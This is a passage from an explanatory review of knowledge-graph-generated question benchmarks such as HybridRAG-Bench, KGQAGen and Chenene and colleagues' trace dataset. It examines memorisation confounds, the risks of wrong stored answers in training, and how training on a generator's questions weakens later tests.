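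Lin and colleagues argue that better general ability can't explain it either, because the models' ratings on LMArena, where people compare two models' replies, rose by only 6.7%. But those ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage increase means little. The 84-point rise is a noticeable improvement, equivalent to winning about 62% of direct comparisons. The fast-changing facts are better evidence, because a model can't work out last month's results by reasoning.

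To avoid testing remembered facts, Lin and colleagues generate questions from scientific papers published after the models' training data ends. Their tool, HybridRAG-Bench, extracts a knowledge graph from the papers and turns paths through it into questions. Models without retrieval still answered roughly 20% to 44% correctly when asked directly. Part of the reason is the type of question. On the papers about AI, Qwen2.5-72B without retrieval got 16% of ordinary multi-hop questions right but 68% of the *counterfactual* ones, which ask what would change if some detail were different. A model can often give a sensible, cautious answer to these without having read the paper. New papers also repeat older facts that models may already know.

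For questions built from Wikidata, a simple precaution is to test every model without tools first and report how much searching changes its score. On KGQAGen, GPT-4o scored 54% from memory and about 60% with each of two methods that let it explore Wikidata. Most of the correct answers in the 60% may have come from memory, so reporting that score alone would make searching look more useful than it may have been. Another option is to rerun old plans on a new snapshot and keep only questions whose answers have changed because of recent events. This would leave few questions, and someone would have to separate real events from late edits to Wikidata.

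### Generated questions as training data

Researchers also use these generators to train agents that search for answers. A program can check each answer, so it can reward a model for every success over thousands of attempts. DeepDive and WebSailor, the two projects that blur identifying details, both generate questions for this training. According to Chenene and colleagues, DeepDive follows paths through a knowledge graph, with a language model choosing each next entity, and WebSailor samples starting entities and explores the graph around them.

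Chenene and colleagues built their own dataset mainly for training. It contains 10,235 *traces*, records of a model solving a question step by step. To get enough correct answers, the team gave the solving model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, clues about the path through the graph. They kept a trace only if its final answer matched the stored one, which left 672 of 1,224 multi-hop attempts, and removed the clues before publishing. An agent trained on the traces will therefore see mostly direct routes to the answer and few examples of recovering from a dead end. The team has not yet trained a model on the traces, so their value for training is untested.

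A wrong stored answer does more harm in training than in a test, where each model loses one question. In training it can teach the model a mistake, because the program rejects the correct solution and keeps any attempt that reaches the wrong answer.

Training a model on a generator's questions also makes new questions from that generator a weaker test of the model. After thousands of questions, the model can learn the generator's patterns, such as which properties it uses most, how it phrases a hidden entity, and that an answer always exists. Its score on new questions then partly measures how well it has learned those patterns, even if none of the questions appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a version of LLaMA2-7B on 8,629 KGQAGen questions, using a method called RoG that also retrieves facts from Wikidata. It scored 27% on the test questions, compared with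 12% for the model without this training or retrieval. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from retrieval and how much from training on similar questions.

It would be more informative to test the trained agent on questions from a different source, such as a hand-written set like MoNaCo or a generator that follows different rules. Every multi-hop question from Chenene and colleagues describes a single target entity, so an agent trained only on those questions might stop at the first entity that fits. DeepAmbigQA would show whether it does, because a plain question in that set has almost nine answers on average.
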